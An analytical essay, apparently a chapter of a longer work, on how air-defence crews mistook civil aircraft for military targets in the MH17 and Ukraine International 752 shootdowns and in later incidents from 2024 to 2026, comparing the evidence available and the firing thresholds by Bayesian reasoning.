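Flight 17 was flying in permitted airspace. From 6 June, Ukraine barred civil aircraft from flying below about 7.9 kilometres over the east of the country, and on 14 July it raised the limit to about 9.7 kilometres. The airliner was at about 10.1 kilometres, 1,000 feet above the closed airspace.

According to the Dutch Safety Board, the June restriction was meant to let military aircraft fly higher, where they would be safer from weapons on the ground. The Dutch government later gave the European Court a slightly different reason. It said the airspace was closed below 9.7 kilometres because of shoulder-fired missiles, and that flights continued above that height because the weapons then in use could not reach them.

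Neither restriction protected airliners from the weapons that Ukraine suspected had caused its losses on 14 and 16 July, which were a Pantsir, another surface-to-air system, or a missile fired by an aircraft. Any of these could have reached an airliner at cruising height, but the Ukrainian authorities did not recognise the danger.

Only Ukraine could have closed this airspace to everyone, because each state controls the air above its own territory. Some other governments could advise their own airlines about flying there or forbid them to do so. The Netherlands had no legal power to stop even Dutch airlines from flying there, and it was not responsible for the route of a Malaysian flight that left from Amsterdam.

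Airlines could also choose to fly elsewhere. One had stopped using Ukrainian airspace in March because of the growing unrest, but the Board found no other airline that changed its routes in response to the conflict in the east. Malaysia Airlines followed the international rules and relied on the information available to the industry. It did not separately assess the risk of flying over the war zone.

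The Board concluded, partly in hindsight, that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close all the airspace over the east as a precaution. It found that no state had explicitly warned its airlines about eastern Ukraine, and that countries at war very rarely close their airspace. Its chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, said that "nobody thought civil aviation was at risk", according to DW's *Dutch report*.

The criticism of Ukraine is still fair, because it does not depend on knowing about the Buk. Ukraine had announced that powerful weapons were hitting its aircraft above 6,000 metres, and it could have worked out what else those weapons could reach. The Board wanted future assessments to include such risks even when nobody can be sure who has a weapon or intends to use it.

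The partial closure made an aircraft's height more informative. Below 9.7 kilometres, any aircraft over the war zone should have been military. Above that limit, 160 airliners passed in a day. A crew could read a target's height from its radar, and a height above the limit suggested an airliner. This was better evidence than the label, but it was not proof, since military aircraft could use any height and some jet transports cruise at 10 kilometres.

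### What the courts decided about the crew

In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague ruled on the case against four men accused of helping to deploy the launcher. It convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of causing the crash and murdering 298 people, and sentenced them to life in prison, according to *The MH17 Judgment and Its Legal Implications*. The court acquitted the fourth man, Oleg Pulatov.

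None of the three convicted men fired the missile. Igor Girkin was the separatists' military commander, Sergey Dubinskiy organised transport for the launcher, and Leonid Kharchenko escorted and guarded it. The court could not establish what the crew did before the launch, who gave the order or why.

The court nevertheless concluded that the crew fired deliberately, since operating a Buk takes a highly trained crew and a set procedure with several stages. It also concluded that the crew believed the target was military. This error made no difference to the verdict, because the defendants were not lawful members of any state's armed forces and so had no right to shoot at military aircraft either.

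The evidence for a mistake is indirect. M58 and the fighters around him were not in the launcher, so their joy shows only what others had told them. A mistake is still by far the most likely explanation. The separatists had wanted the launcher as protection against the Ukrainian air force, and an attack on a Malaysian airliner would have gained them nothing. They also rushed the weapon out of the country once they knew what it had hit.

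In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the crew had fired "most likely in the mistaken belief that it was a military aircraft". The court held Russia responsible whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had launched the missile, so it did not decide which of them had. The Dutch government had argued that the crew must have been Russian, since the separatists had no trained operators and training would take years.

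The European Court then examined whether the attack had complied with the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish between military and civilian targets and do everything feasible to check what they are attacking. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the duty to distinguish. The judges did not have to settle this, because a mistake could count as reasonable only if those in charge had taken the available precautions.

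The judges found that nobody had checked the target. A lone launcher could not be used to tell a civil aircraft from a military one, so deploying it without another way to identify targets was itself unlawful. Russia had refused Dutch requests for information about the crew and for an interview with the commander of the brigade concerned. It gave the judges no evidence of a check, and they inferred from this silence that there had been none. That inference is weaker evidence than a record of what the crew did, but only Russia had that record, and it had every reason to produce one that showed precautions.

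The Dutch government listed four steps that Russia could have taken:

- It could have closed its own airspace near the border, so that flights bound for Russia no longer crossed the area.
- Civil or military air traffic controllers could have told the crew which aircraft nearby were airliners.
- Russia could have told Ukraine that the launcher was there, which would have allowed Ukraine to act.
- It could have published a warning to airlines.

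The European Court called these "the very minimum steps" and said the failure to take any of them showed a cavalier attitude to civilian lives.

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had also found Russia responsible in May 2025, according to *Downing of flight MH17, war in Ukraine* (2025), a news article republished on a blog. That finding concerned state responsibility and gives no information about what the crew could see.

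### Russia's denial

Russia has denied any involvement. Early in the European case, it disputed that it had supplied the missile and that the launch site was in separatist territory. It did not take part in the later proceedings that decided the case.

In the Dutch trial, Pulatov's lawyers relied on work by Almaz-Antey that put the launch near Zaroshchenske, a different village. The District Court of The Hague gave this work little weight because Almaz-Antey was under sanctions over the crash and Dutch and Belgian experts could not reproduce its calculations. The judges also noted that material from the Russian authorities had repeatedly turned out to be forged or altered.

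The defence also suggested that a Ukrainian Buk had fired at an Air India aircraft further east and hit Flight 17 by accident. The court rejected this because the Air India flight was already far out of range. A launcher aiming at it would also have sent its radar beam east, while Flight 17 was approaching from the north-west, so the missile would have had no echo from the Malaysian aircraft to follow.

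Several kinds of evidence before the court counted against these theories and pointed to the same field. The directions of the smoke trail in photographs from Torez and Snizhne crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images showed scorched ground and wide tracks that were absent the day before the crash. Investigators also found a fragment in a crew member's body that matched a shape used in only one type of Buk warhead. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much varied evidence so quickly without leaving a trace.

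The European Court of Human Rights also found that Russia's inquiries had been piecemeal and had aimed to shift the blame to Ukraine, and that Russia had released inaccurate and fabricated information. Russia's denial makes similar accidents harder to prevent, because the crew has never explained its decision.

### Was this an error of discrimination?

The Buk crew made an error of discrimination in the narrow sense that somebody judged an airliner to be a military aircraft. The Vincennes crew could interrogate transponders and had airline timetables and radios, but it misread its displays and did not call air traffic controllers. The Buk crew, by contrast, had left behind most of its means of telling an airliner from a military aircraft. Its equipment could show only whether Flight 17 was a friendly military aircraft, and correctly indicated that it was not.

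This does not excuse the crew. People trained to operate a Buk would have known what "foe" meant on a lone launcher, and they could still measure the target's height, speed and course, which fit an airliner at least as well as a military transport. Either the crew knew that airliners were crossing the area and fired without good evidence that the target was military, or the people who sent them had failed to tell them this crucial fact.

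When the Ukrainian controllers lost contact with Flight 17, they phoned their Russian counterparts in Rostov, who were due to take over the flight and had seen its mark break up on their own screen. Russian air traffic control was therefore already following the aircraft as an airliner. With a phone line to the launcher, the Rostov controllers could have told the crew that the aircraft was an airliner, which the crew's radar could not show.

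Secrecy may explain part of the failure, because publishing a warning or informing Ukraine would have revealed a weapon whose presence Russia has always denied. Secrecy does not explain why nobody arranged for the crew to check with controllers, which could have been done privately.

The most serious mistake was therefore deploying the launcher alone beneath a busy air route. A complete battery might also have fired on the airliner, since the crew of the Vincennes misidentified one with far better equipment. But the Navy's remedies after 1988, clearer displays and more training in reading them, would have done little to help a crew whose display labeled airliners and enemy aircraft the same way.

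## Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020

The Buk crew in Ukraine had no link to anyone who could identify its target, but the Iranian launcher that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 was part of a national air defence network. A centre in that network had approved the flight about twenty minutes before the launcher's operator mistook the climbing Boeing 737 for a cruise missile and fired. All 176 people aboard died.

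### An open airport on high alert

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike near Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a general in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which has its own air defences alongside those of the regular armed forces. At about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January, Iran retaliated by firing some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran expected the United States to strike back and moved mobile air-defence launchers to temporary positions around Tehran.

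The most detailed account from outside Iran is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by officials who used classified intelligence. Canada had lost 55 citizens and wanted reparations, which gave it reasons to judge Iran harshly, but the officials also stated where they had found nothing to contradict Iran's claims.

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard Corps's aerospace force, said afterwards that his units had been on the highest level of alert, with fingers "hovering over buttons to fire". He also said that the air defence network had warned every unit several times of incoming cruise missiles. No American attack came, so these warnings were false alarms, but they gave operators a reason to expect a missile, much as intelligence reports had led the crew of the Vincennes to expect an attack.

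Imam Khomeini International Airport, south of Tehran, stayed open, although Iran had placed missile launchers directly in the path of its traffic. Between midnight and Flight 752's departure at 06:12, 21 airliners landed there and nine took off, an average of one flight every 12 minutes.

Iran's military said it had assessed the danger of mistaking an airliner for an attacker. It rated the risk "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four parallel airways in western Iran and "low" for departures from Tehran's airport. Controllers stopped using the western airways at about 05:15, because Iran thought it would have too little time to redirect aircraft there if the United States attacked. Global Affairs Canada objected that aircraft leaving Tehran would have been just as hard to redirect. The objection is sound, because Iran thought an attack might reach Tehran and had moved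 launchers there in response.

Iran sent airlines no warning before the crash. At 03:40 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American carriers from Tehran's airspace because of the potential for "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine was not on the agency's distribution list. Iran's final report criticised Ukraine International Airlines for not following events on social media. It also acknowledged that no other airline departing that morning had restricted its flights.

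### Permission for each departure

Only one precaution applied to Flight 752. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the military told civilian controllers at about 04:00 that a flight could start its engines only after the defence network had detected and cleared it. Until then, controllers had issued clearances themselves and sent the flight details to the military. The change was meant to help the network identify airliners correctly and avoid firing on them.

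Flight 752's pilots asked to start their engines at 05:51. The control tower contacted Tehran's area control centre, which forwarded the request to the air defence coordination centre at about 05:54. The coordination centre approved it, and the tower cleared the aircraft for take-off at 06:10.

The flight left almost an hour late, after the airline had unloaded baggage to reduce the aircraft's weight. A launcher crew with only a timetable would therefore have had no reason to expect it at that time. The coordination centre had approved the departure that morning, but this approval only determined whether the aircraft could leave. To protect it in the air, someone also had to tell the launcher crews where and when to expect it.

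### Iran's account, from the move to the second missile

The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries short-range missiles, one radar to find targets and another to track them. Its missiles have a range of 12 to 16 kilometres and can hit targets up to 6 kilometres high. The vehicle generally needs a crew of three or four, but Iran's reports describe only one operator's decisions.

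The unit reached Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, around midnight. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, says the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54 for tactical reasons and that this introduced an error in its direction system. After a move, the crew should check that north on the display matches true north. Iran put the error at 107 degrees in its factual report of July 2020 and 105 in the final one. Iran also claimed that the unit was on standby until 06:07.

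The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran gave this sequence, with a tolerance of three seconds for each time:

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:21 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre |
| 06:14:41 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:59 | The first missile's fuse activates near the airliner |
| 06:15:11 | He fires the second missile |
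| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

The operator's report never reached the coordination centre. Under Iran's procedures, an operator had to hold fire if he could not contact the centre and receive an order. Instead, he decided on his own that the target was a threat and fired 20 seconds after trying to report it. His radar then showed the aircraft continuing on its path, so he fired again.

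Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. In Iran's timeline, about 45 seconds passed between detection and launch, but the operator still had reason to feel hurried. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cross the launcher's 16-kilometre range in about 64 seconds. Attackers also tend to destroy such launchers first, so he may have feared for his life. The rule about holding fire was meant for situations like this, when an operator felt sure of a threat but could not check.

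The Iranian investigators described a chain of four events: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. They argued that the operator would not have shot down the airliner if any one of them had not happened.

### The true and the apparent flight path

On a map with the launcher at the centre and north at the top, the airliner was to the lower right, at a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying towards the upper left on a course of 309 degrees. Rotating its position and course clockwise around the launcher by 107 degrees, while leaving north at the top, would put the airliner on the left, slightly below the launcher, and flying towards the upper right.

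| | True | On the operator's display |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the launcher | 143° (south-east) | 250° (west-south-west) |
| Direction of flight | 309° (north-west) | 56° (north-east) |

The apparent direction of flight is the true course plus 107 degrees, minus 360. Binnie, in the Janes article *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, noticed that Iran's July 2020 report gave this direction as 56 degrees on its map but 52 in its text. The calculation supports the map's figure of 56. The difference doesn't matter, because on either course an airliner leaving Tehran would appear to be arriving from the direction of Iraq.

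Because of where Iran had put the launcher, the airliner really was flying almost towards it. A course straight to the launcher would have been 323 degrees, only 14 degrees from the airliner's real course. On the display, a course straight to the launcher would have been 70 degrees, also 14 degrees from the apparent course. The misalignment therefore changed where the aircraft seemed to have come from but did not create the impression that it was approaching the launcher.

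The final report's figure of 105 degrees would put the apparent bearing at 248 degrees and the course at 54, with the same result.

### Evidence that the misalignment did not alter

Rotating a radar picture does not change the distance, speed or height it shows for an aircraft. Missile experts told Global Affairs Canada that the rotation should not have affected the operator's view of the airliner's speed and climb. Flight 752 was climbing normally after take-off, which is evidence that it was an airliner rather than an incoming cruise missile.

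Suppose, for illustration, that the operator believed one track in ten was a cruise missile, that 80% of missiles would come from the south-west, and that only 5% of airliners would appear there on a correct display. A track from the south-west would then multiply the odds of a missile by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, making the probability 64%. If a steady climb were 20 times as likely from an airliner as from a missile, noticing the climb would lower the probability to 8%.

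Even the higher figure might not have justified firing. If a missile would kill 30 people and a wrong shot would kill 176, firing reduces expected deaths only when the probability of a missile is above 176 / 206, or about 85%. All these inputs are guesses, but they help separate two mistakes. The misalignment made a missile seem much more likely, and the operator then either overlooked the climb or gave it too little weight.

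Global Affairs Canada did not know how precisely this Tor displayed height, but said the precision could have affected the operator's ability to tell a climbing aircraft from a descending one. Its experts also thought he might have fixated on his assigned sector, which seemed to face Iraq because the system was misaligned. Targets in that sector would have looked especially suspicious and drawn his attention away from other evidence.

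The Canadian team was inconsistent about whether the Tor alone could distinguish a large airliner from a cruise missile. It wrote that a unit in good condition should let its operator do so, but later that the system could not easily do so by itself. The second judgement fits the team's description of the equipment better. The main screen on such systems usually shows only an icon for an unidentified object. The radar may measure echo strength, a rough guide to size, but the team did not know whether this operator could see or use that measurement.

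Some Tors can also interrogate transponders, but Russian IFF equipment often uses a different radio band from civil aircraft. If this unit had such equipment, Flight 752 might not have replied even though its transponder was working. The operators could not then have used a missing reply to tell whether the target was an airliner. The team could not establish whether the unit had IFF or whether anyone had switched it on.

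The Tor also has a television camera. It was still dark, so the camera might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although other lights near the horizon could have obscured them. Iran has not said whether the operator used the camera. His identification of the target therefore remains the least explained of the four links, although Iran's account depends on it most.

### The aircraft that took off first

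The misalignment would have affected every aircraft that the Tor detected. After the reported move at 04:54, four airliners took off before Flight 752, at 05:00, 05:07, 05:17 and 05:39. They followed similar paths, so they too should have seemed to come from the south-west, but nobody fired at them.

No public evidence confirms that the unit had identified these aircraft correctly. Global Affairs Canada inferred that the operator had very likely consulted his command about earlier departures, because Iran's procedures required it. His commanders should then have noticed that he was reporting aircraft in the wrong place and told him to correct the alignment or stand down. Its team had no record of such conversations, and concluded that Iran had tracked several targets but "could not differentiate between passenger aircraft and legitimate threats".

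If the radar was on, the operator might have let the earlier flights pass without knowing what they were, or he might not have noticed them. Their safe passage therefore doesn't show that he identified them correctly.

Iran's claim that the Tor was on standby offers a further explanation. If its radar was off until 06:07, the operator could not have seen the four earlier flights and had been operating it for about seven minutes when he detected Flight 752. The Canadian team thought standby was implausible for a unit on the highest alert. It was also puzzled that moving the Tor 100 metres had misaligned it, since a Tor can drive that far under its own power and does not normally need recalibration afterwards. A crew would normally switch a Tor off to carry it by trailer, which could make it lose its orientation, but the team found nothing to confirm that this had happened.

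Either version of the error implicates more people than the operator. If the error dated from the unit's arrival at midnight, the command had about six hours and nine departures to detect it. If Iran's version is right, the command had far less opportunity to detect it, but brought a launcher into operation beside a busy airport without making sure that its display pointed the right way.

### Who knew that it was an airliner

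Flight 752's identity was available to both civilian and military authorities. Its transponder was answering civilian radar, and it was broadcasting its position through ADS-B, a system that lets receivers on the ground follow an aircraft. The public could also follow it on the flight-tracking site Flightradar24. The site's *Ukrainian flight PS752 crashes shortly after take off from Tehran* records that its receivers picked up the aircraft's signal until 06:14, the minute the first missile exploded.

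A military-run office in Tehran's area control centre was responsible for coordinating civilian and military traffic. According to Iran's final report, the office received civilian radar data and Flight 752's details, and its task was to help air defences distinguish commercial flights from unknown or hostile ones. Global Affairs Canada could not determine whether any of this information reached the Tor unit or its immediate commanders. Iran has not explained where the unit stood in the chain of command or which centre should have briefed it.

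The two possibilities call for different fixes. If nobody sent the information, Iran had checked flights before departure without giving the result to the people who could shoot at them. If the unit received it, somebody failed to use it or could not match it to the display. The misalignment could have caused such a failure, because the airliner's reported position would have been in the south-east while its echo appeared in the west-south-west.

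That mismatch should also have exposed the error. An operator expecting an airliner in the south-east would have found no echo there and an unexplained target elsewhere at the same distance and height. Some countries mark civilian air lanes by hand on older radar displays and check them with the unit's command. On this Tor, every departure would have appeared outside its marked lane. Either method would have helped only if somebody had taken the discrepancy as a sign of faulty equipment rather than a hostile aircraft.

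A successful call to the coordination centre might have had the same effect. Binnie suggested that the centre could have realised the Tor was misaligned, because it had already cleared the flight. But the operator would have reported a target where the centre's radar showed no such aircraft. The centre might have recognised the mistake or feared that its own radar had missed a low-flying missile.

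### Four safeguards that could fail together

Hajizadeh blamed jamming or an overloaded network for the failed call. Global Affairs Canada found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, either because the radio links lacked capacity or because the people receiving reports had too much work. It could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. It also noted that an outage should have affected other launchers, and that Iran had not said whether it did.

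Any overload of communications would have come from the same alert that had put the launcher near the airport. Iran was relying on those communications to prevent mistakes when many units were likely to be using them. The alert also led the operator to expect a missile and to see delay as dangerous. The safeguards therefore did not fail independently, which makes their number less reassuring.

Suppose each of Iran's four links had a one in 100 chance of occurring. If they were independent, all four would occur together once in 100 million opportunities. If a night of high alert raised each chance to one in three, they would occur together once in 81. These numbers are again only illustrative, but an assessment based on quiet nights could have made the danger on the night of the shootdown seem tiny when it was serious.

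The Aviation Safety Network quotes the final report as attributing the failure of Iran's protective measures to "an unanticipated error in threat identifications". Perhaps nobody foresaw a misalignment of this size, but misidentification itself was foreseeable, since Iran had assessed that risk and introduced military clearance to prevent it. After the crash, Iran's military reassessed the risk using the actual chain of events and still concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly and needed no further protection. This conclusion is hard to accept, because the reassessment took into account that the existing protection had failed.

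The most reliable remedy would have been to close the airspace around Tehran while the launchers were on alert, so that crews had no airliners to distinguish from missiles. If Iran was determined to keep flights moving, it could have kept the launcher away from the departure route or given its crew a separate source of flight information. More training in reading the display might also have helped, but the crew needed some way to discover that the display was wrong.

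### Investigation and prosecution

Iranian officials first blamed a technical fault and dismissed reports of a missile as psychological warfare. After three days, Iran acknowledged that its forces had shot down the airliner by mistake. By then workers had bulldozed the crash site and removed most of the wreckage, which prevented foreign investigators from examining it where it fell.

Iran's final report in March 2021 blamed a misaligned radar and an operator's error. Canada replied that the report "makes no attempt to answer critical questions", according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). The investigators had treated the military's conduct as outside their remit, even though three of the four links in Iran's own chain of events concerned what a military operator did or failed to do after detecting the target. *Flight PS752,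 The Lonely Fight For Justice* also cites an ICAO audit which found that Iranian law did not provide for accident investigators to be independent.

These weaknesses limit what anyone can conclude about the operator, but they don't make a deliberate attack on an airliner likely. Global Affairs Canada found no evidence of premeditation and judged that the operator had probably mistaken the flight for a hostile target. It also found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he had fired without permission. However, it obtained information that he might have trained others to use the Tor, which, if true, would make inexperience a poor explanation.

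Iran maintained that human error caused the shootdown, and its investigators wrote in 2020 that military reforms had reduced the chance of a repeat to "an improbable level". Canada replied that Iran had not shown what these reforms were, and that senior officials shared responsibility. Iranian prosecutors had indicted ten people by June 2021 without publishing their names or the evidence, and a military court convicted ten people in April 2023. That July, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice. They accused Iran of failing to take practicable steps to prevent the shootdown and failing to investigate and prosecute it impartially.

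## Mistaken attacks since 2024, and what the cases share

Less than five years after Iran shot down Flight 752, a missile appears to have damaged another airliner near an open airport, at Grozny in southern Russia. Danish soldiers later fired into the air while a passenger plane flew over, Kuwait shot down three American jets, and a light aircraft crashed near Moscow amid claims that Russian air defences had hit it. There is much less public evidence on these cases than on the three main shootdowns.

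### An airliner over Grozny

On 25 December 2024 Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, an Embraer 190 with 67 people aboard, was flying from Baku to Grozny when it lost its GPS signal over Russia. The captain turned back for Baku because of bad weather. Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash* summarises what Kazakhstan's investigators found on the flight recorders. After the captain decided to turn back, the cockpit microphones picked up two sounds from outside the aircraft, 24 seconds apart. All three hydraulic systems failed within about half a minute of the first sound, and the pilots lost the main flight controls. The aircraft crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan; 38 people died and 29 survived.

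Kazakhstan's interim report of December 2025 concluded that fragments from a missile warhead had presumably caused the damage, according to Vedomosti's *Россия и Азербайджан договорились завершить «кризис эмоций»* (2026). The investigators found no traces of explosive and did not establish whose missile it was. By March 2026 they had received all the expert assessments and expected to present final conclusions within months, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026).

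The governments have gone further than the investigators. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had launched two missiles at Ukrainian drones and that they exploded about ten metres from the airliner because of a technical malfunction, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. In April 2026, Russia and Azerbaijan jointly attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system", as translated in Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026).

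The evidence therefore establishes well that a Russian air defence system damaged the aircraft, but not that the system's crew mistook it for a drone. On Putin's account, nobody had chosen the airliner as a target, just as nobody had chosen the Siberia Airlines flight that a stray Ukrainian missile destroyed in 2001. The recorded sounds are some evidence against this. If each was a warhead exploding, two missiles reached the same aircraft 24 seconds apart. At 400 kilometres an hour, the airliner would have moved about 2.7 kilometres in that time, so two stray missiles would have had to come close to it in different places. A launcher that was tracking the airliner, whether through a crew's mistake or a fault, would explain both explosions more easily.

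A fuller explanation may never come. Russia closed its criminal case, and JAMnews reports that Azerbaijan has in effect dropped its demand that Russia punish those responsible.

### Shots beneath an airliner in Denmark

On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers at the Borris training camp in western Jutland fired 43 shots at what they took for drones. They were guarding Ukrainian trainees, and unknown drones had reportedly flown over Copenhagen Airport less than a week before. *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026) describes earlier sightings at the camp, including a drone that hovered 30 metres up and shone a light on a building. On another night, soldiers fired nine shots at drones and missed.

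While the soldiers were on guard on 28 September, a Dash 8 turboprop of the Norwegian airline Widerøe flew over the camp on its way to Billund. The armed forces first said that the soldiers had fired at 20:20, well after the plane had gone. The broadcaster TV 2 then found villagers who had heard shots earlier. One of them had sent a message at 20:09 that read, "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp", according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). Flight-tracking data put the aircraft over the camp between 20:06 and 20:07.

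On 1 October 2026 the head of the Danish army, Major General Peter Boysen, acknowledged that the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) notes that the army had already reached this estimate before its November 2025 report, which nevertheless gave the later time. The new report does not explain why.

Boysen maintains that nobody fired at the airliner. The soldiers told him they were certain they had shot at drones, in a completely different direction. He also said their bullets could rise only about 1,900 metres, while the aircraft flew at 2,100 metres and came no closer than about 2,700 metres. Earlier reports put the aircraft higher, at 2,800 metres.

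The range of the bullets is good evidence that the passengers were in little danger, but the soldiers could still have been aiming at the airliner. The direction of fire would be much better evidence of their target. So far, the evidence for that direction comes from the memories of the soldiers, who have an obvious interest in the answer.

The number of drones in Denmark that month is also uncertain. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reports that by June 2026 eight of the country's 12 police districts had finished their inquiries, and none of the eight could say with certainty that there had been illegal drones. Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe* reports that the government and the military nevertheless said in June that drones of unknown origin had flown over the country.

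### Jets over Kuwait and a light aircraft near Moscow

On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US Air Force F-15E jets supporting American operations against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reported that US Central Command called the shootdown a mistake made "during active combat" that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. In September the US Congressional Research Service also counted the three jets as losses to friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

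The cause is less certain. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays this account, in which Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port, and their radar then showed jets flying towards them. While its investigation continued, Central Command declined to confirm that a Kuwaiti aircraft was involved.

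American fighters normally carry the encrypted IFF that airliners lack, and Kuwait was an ally, so the defenders should have had their best means of identifying the jets as friendly. Nobody has said publicly whether the pilot interrogated the jets or they replied. If the Journal's sources are right, the same belief about a group of aircraft led to every shot, so the three losses are closer to one mistake than to three.

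The evidence is weakest for the light aircraft that crashed beside the Oka river at Kolomna, near Moscow, on 20 March 2026, killing both people aboard. The claim that air defences had mistaken it for a Ukrainian drone came from a Russian Telegram channel citing unnamed sources, as Focus' *Перпутали с украинским БпЛА* reports. The regional emergencies ministry confirmed only the crash. Russia's defence ministry had not commented, according to haqqin.az's *Россияне сбили свой гражданский самолет*.

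Other outlets, including UNN in *Near Moscow, air defense shot down a light-engine aircraft*, repeated the claim but attributed it to Russian media and added no evidence. The claim is plausible because Moscow's mayor reported that air defences had destroyed more than 20 drones heading for the city that day. It remains an allegation, since light aircraft also crash for many ordinary reasons.

### How drones weaken the evidence of speed and size

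In three of these four cases, the shooters were, or may have been, looking for drones, and in Kuwait drones were part of the attack. Speed and size are much less useful to a crew for identifying drones than for identifying missiles and jets.

A cruise missile flies at about 900 kilometres an hour, so a defender who expects only such missiles can safely ignore every track slower than 300 kilometres an hour. That rule would miss the long-range drones that Russia and Iran use, which fly at about 180 kilometres an hour, close to the speed of a small private aeroplane. Without the rule, the defender must consider light aircraft, helicopters and even birds as possible threats. Ukraine has also converted ordinary light aeroplanes into long-range drones, and radar may be unable to tell these from piloted aeroplanes.

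Size is difficult to use because small objects return weak echoes. The strength of an echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, which is a measure of how much of the signal it reflects, and falls with the fourth power of distance:

echo strength ∝ radar cross-section / distance⁴

A radar's maximum detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section. If a radar can detect an airliner with a cross-section of 100 square metres at 200 kilometres, it can detect a small drone of 0.01 square metres at only 20 kilometres. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in less than seven minutes, and it may fly too low to be detected even at that range. A large bird can return an equally weak echo.

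Soldiers who rely on their eyes at night have a similar problem, because it is hard to judge how far away a light is in the dark. How fast an object seems to cross the sky depends on its speed divided by its distance. The Dash 8 at Borris came within about 2,700 metres of the soldiers. If it was flying at 400 kilometres an hour, it would have seemed to cross the sky as fast as a drone 250 metres away flying at 37 kilometres an hour. The soldiers could therefore have confused the two, although this comparison does not establish that they did.

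Defences against drones can also remove evidence that an aircraft is legitimate. Jamming satellite navigation may send a drone off course, but airliners use the same signals to calculate the position they broadcast over ADS-B. An airliner that has lost GPS may broadcast a wrong position or none, so an air-defence crew that checks its radar against those broadcasts may see a mismatch and become more suspicious. Azerbaijani officials cited recorded jamming as evidence of outside interference with Flight 8243.

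Crews should be more reluctant to fire near airliners when the threat is a drone, since most drones carry much less explosive than a cruise missile. The drone that hit the Kuwaiti port killed six people, while Flight 8243 carried 67. With those numbers, and counting only deaths, a crew should fire only if the probability that its target is a drone exceeds 67 / 73, or about 92%. For a light aircraft with two people aboard, the threshold is 2 / 8, or 25%. The threshold is therefore lowest for small civil aircraft, which are also the aircraft that most resemble drones.

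### The three main cases compared

Much more is known about the three main airliner cases, enough to compare what the crews expected with what they could have learned.

| | Iran Air 655 | Malaysia Airlines 17 | Ukraine International 752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of attack | Gun battle with Iranian boats, and an intelligence warning for that weekend | Air strikes and heavy losses the day before | Highest alert, and repeated false warnings of cruise missiles |
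| Time available | About seven minutes from take-off to launch | At least two minutes before the airliner could pass overhead, and no sign of an attack | About 45 seconds from detection to launch |
| Nearby traffic | At least 1,775 flights a week through Oman's control centre | 160 airliners that day, with the nearest 33 km away | One flight every 12 minutes overnight |
| Correct evidence | Steady climb, civil transponder code, timetable | Flight plan, transponder, civil radar track | Approved departure, transponder, ADS-B, steady climb |
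| Who held it | The ship itself and civil controllers | Ukrainian and Russian controllers | Civil controllers, the air defence coordination centre and the public |
| Why it did not reach the shooter | The crew misread its displays and did not call controllers | Nobody had linked the launcher to controllers | The display was misaligned and a call to the centre failed. It is unknown whether anyone briefed the unit |

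In every case, someone knew the aircraft was an airliner while the crew was deciding whether to fire, but different obstacles kept each crew from finding out. A better display might have helped the Vincennes crew. The Buk crew needed a telephone to reach someone who knew, and the Tor crew needed a way to detect that its display was misaligned.

All three crews also expected an attack, which affects how much evidence they needed. A useful form of Bayes' rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

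odds after the evidence = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence

To reach the firing threshold, a crew needed to start with odds of an attack at least equal to the threshold odds divided by the strength of the evidence. The next table applies this calculation to the illustrative figures used earlier for each case, counting only deaths. For Flight 752, the evidence combines the apparent approach from the south-west, which favoured a missile by 16 to 1, with the climb, which favoured an airliner by 20 to 1.

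| Case | Threshold for firing | Strength of the evidence for an attacker | Probability needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 89% | 2 | 80% |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 | 91% | 1 | 91% |
| Ukraine International 752 | 85% | 0.8 | 88% |
| Ukraine International 752, ignoring the climb | 85% | 16 | 27% |

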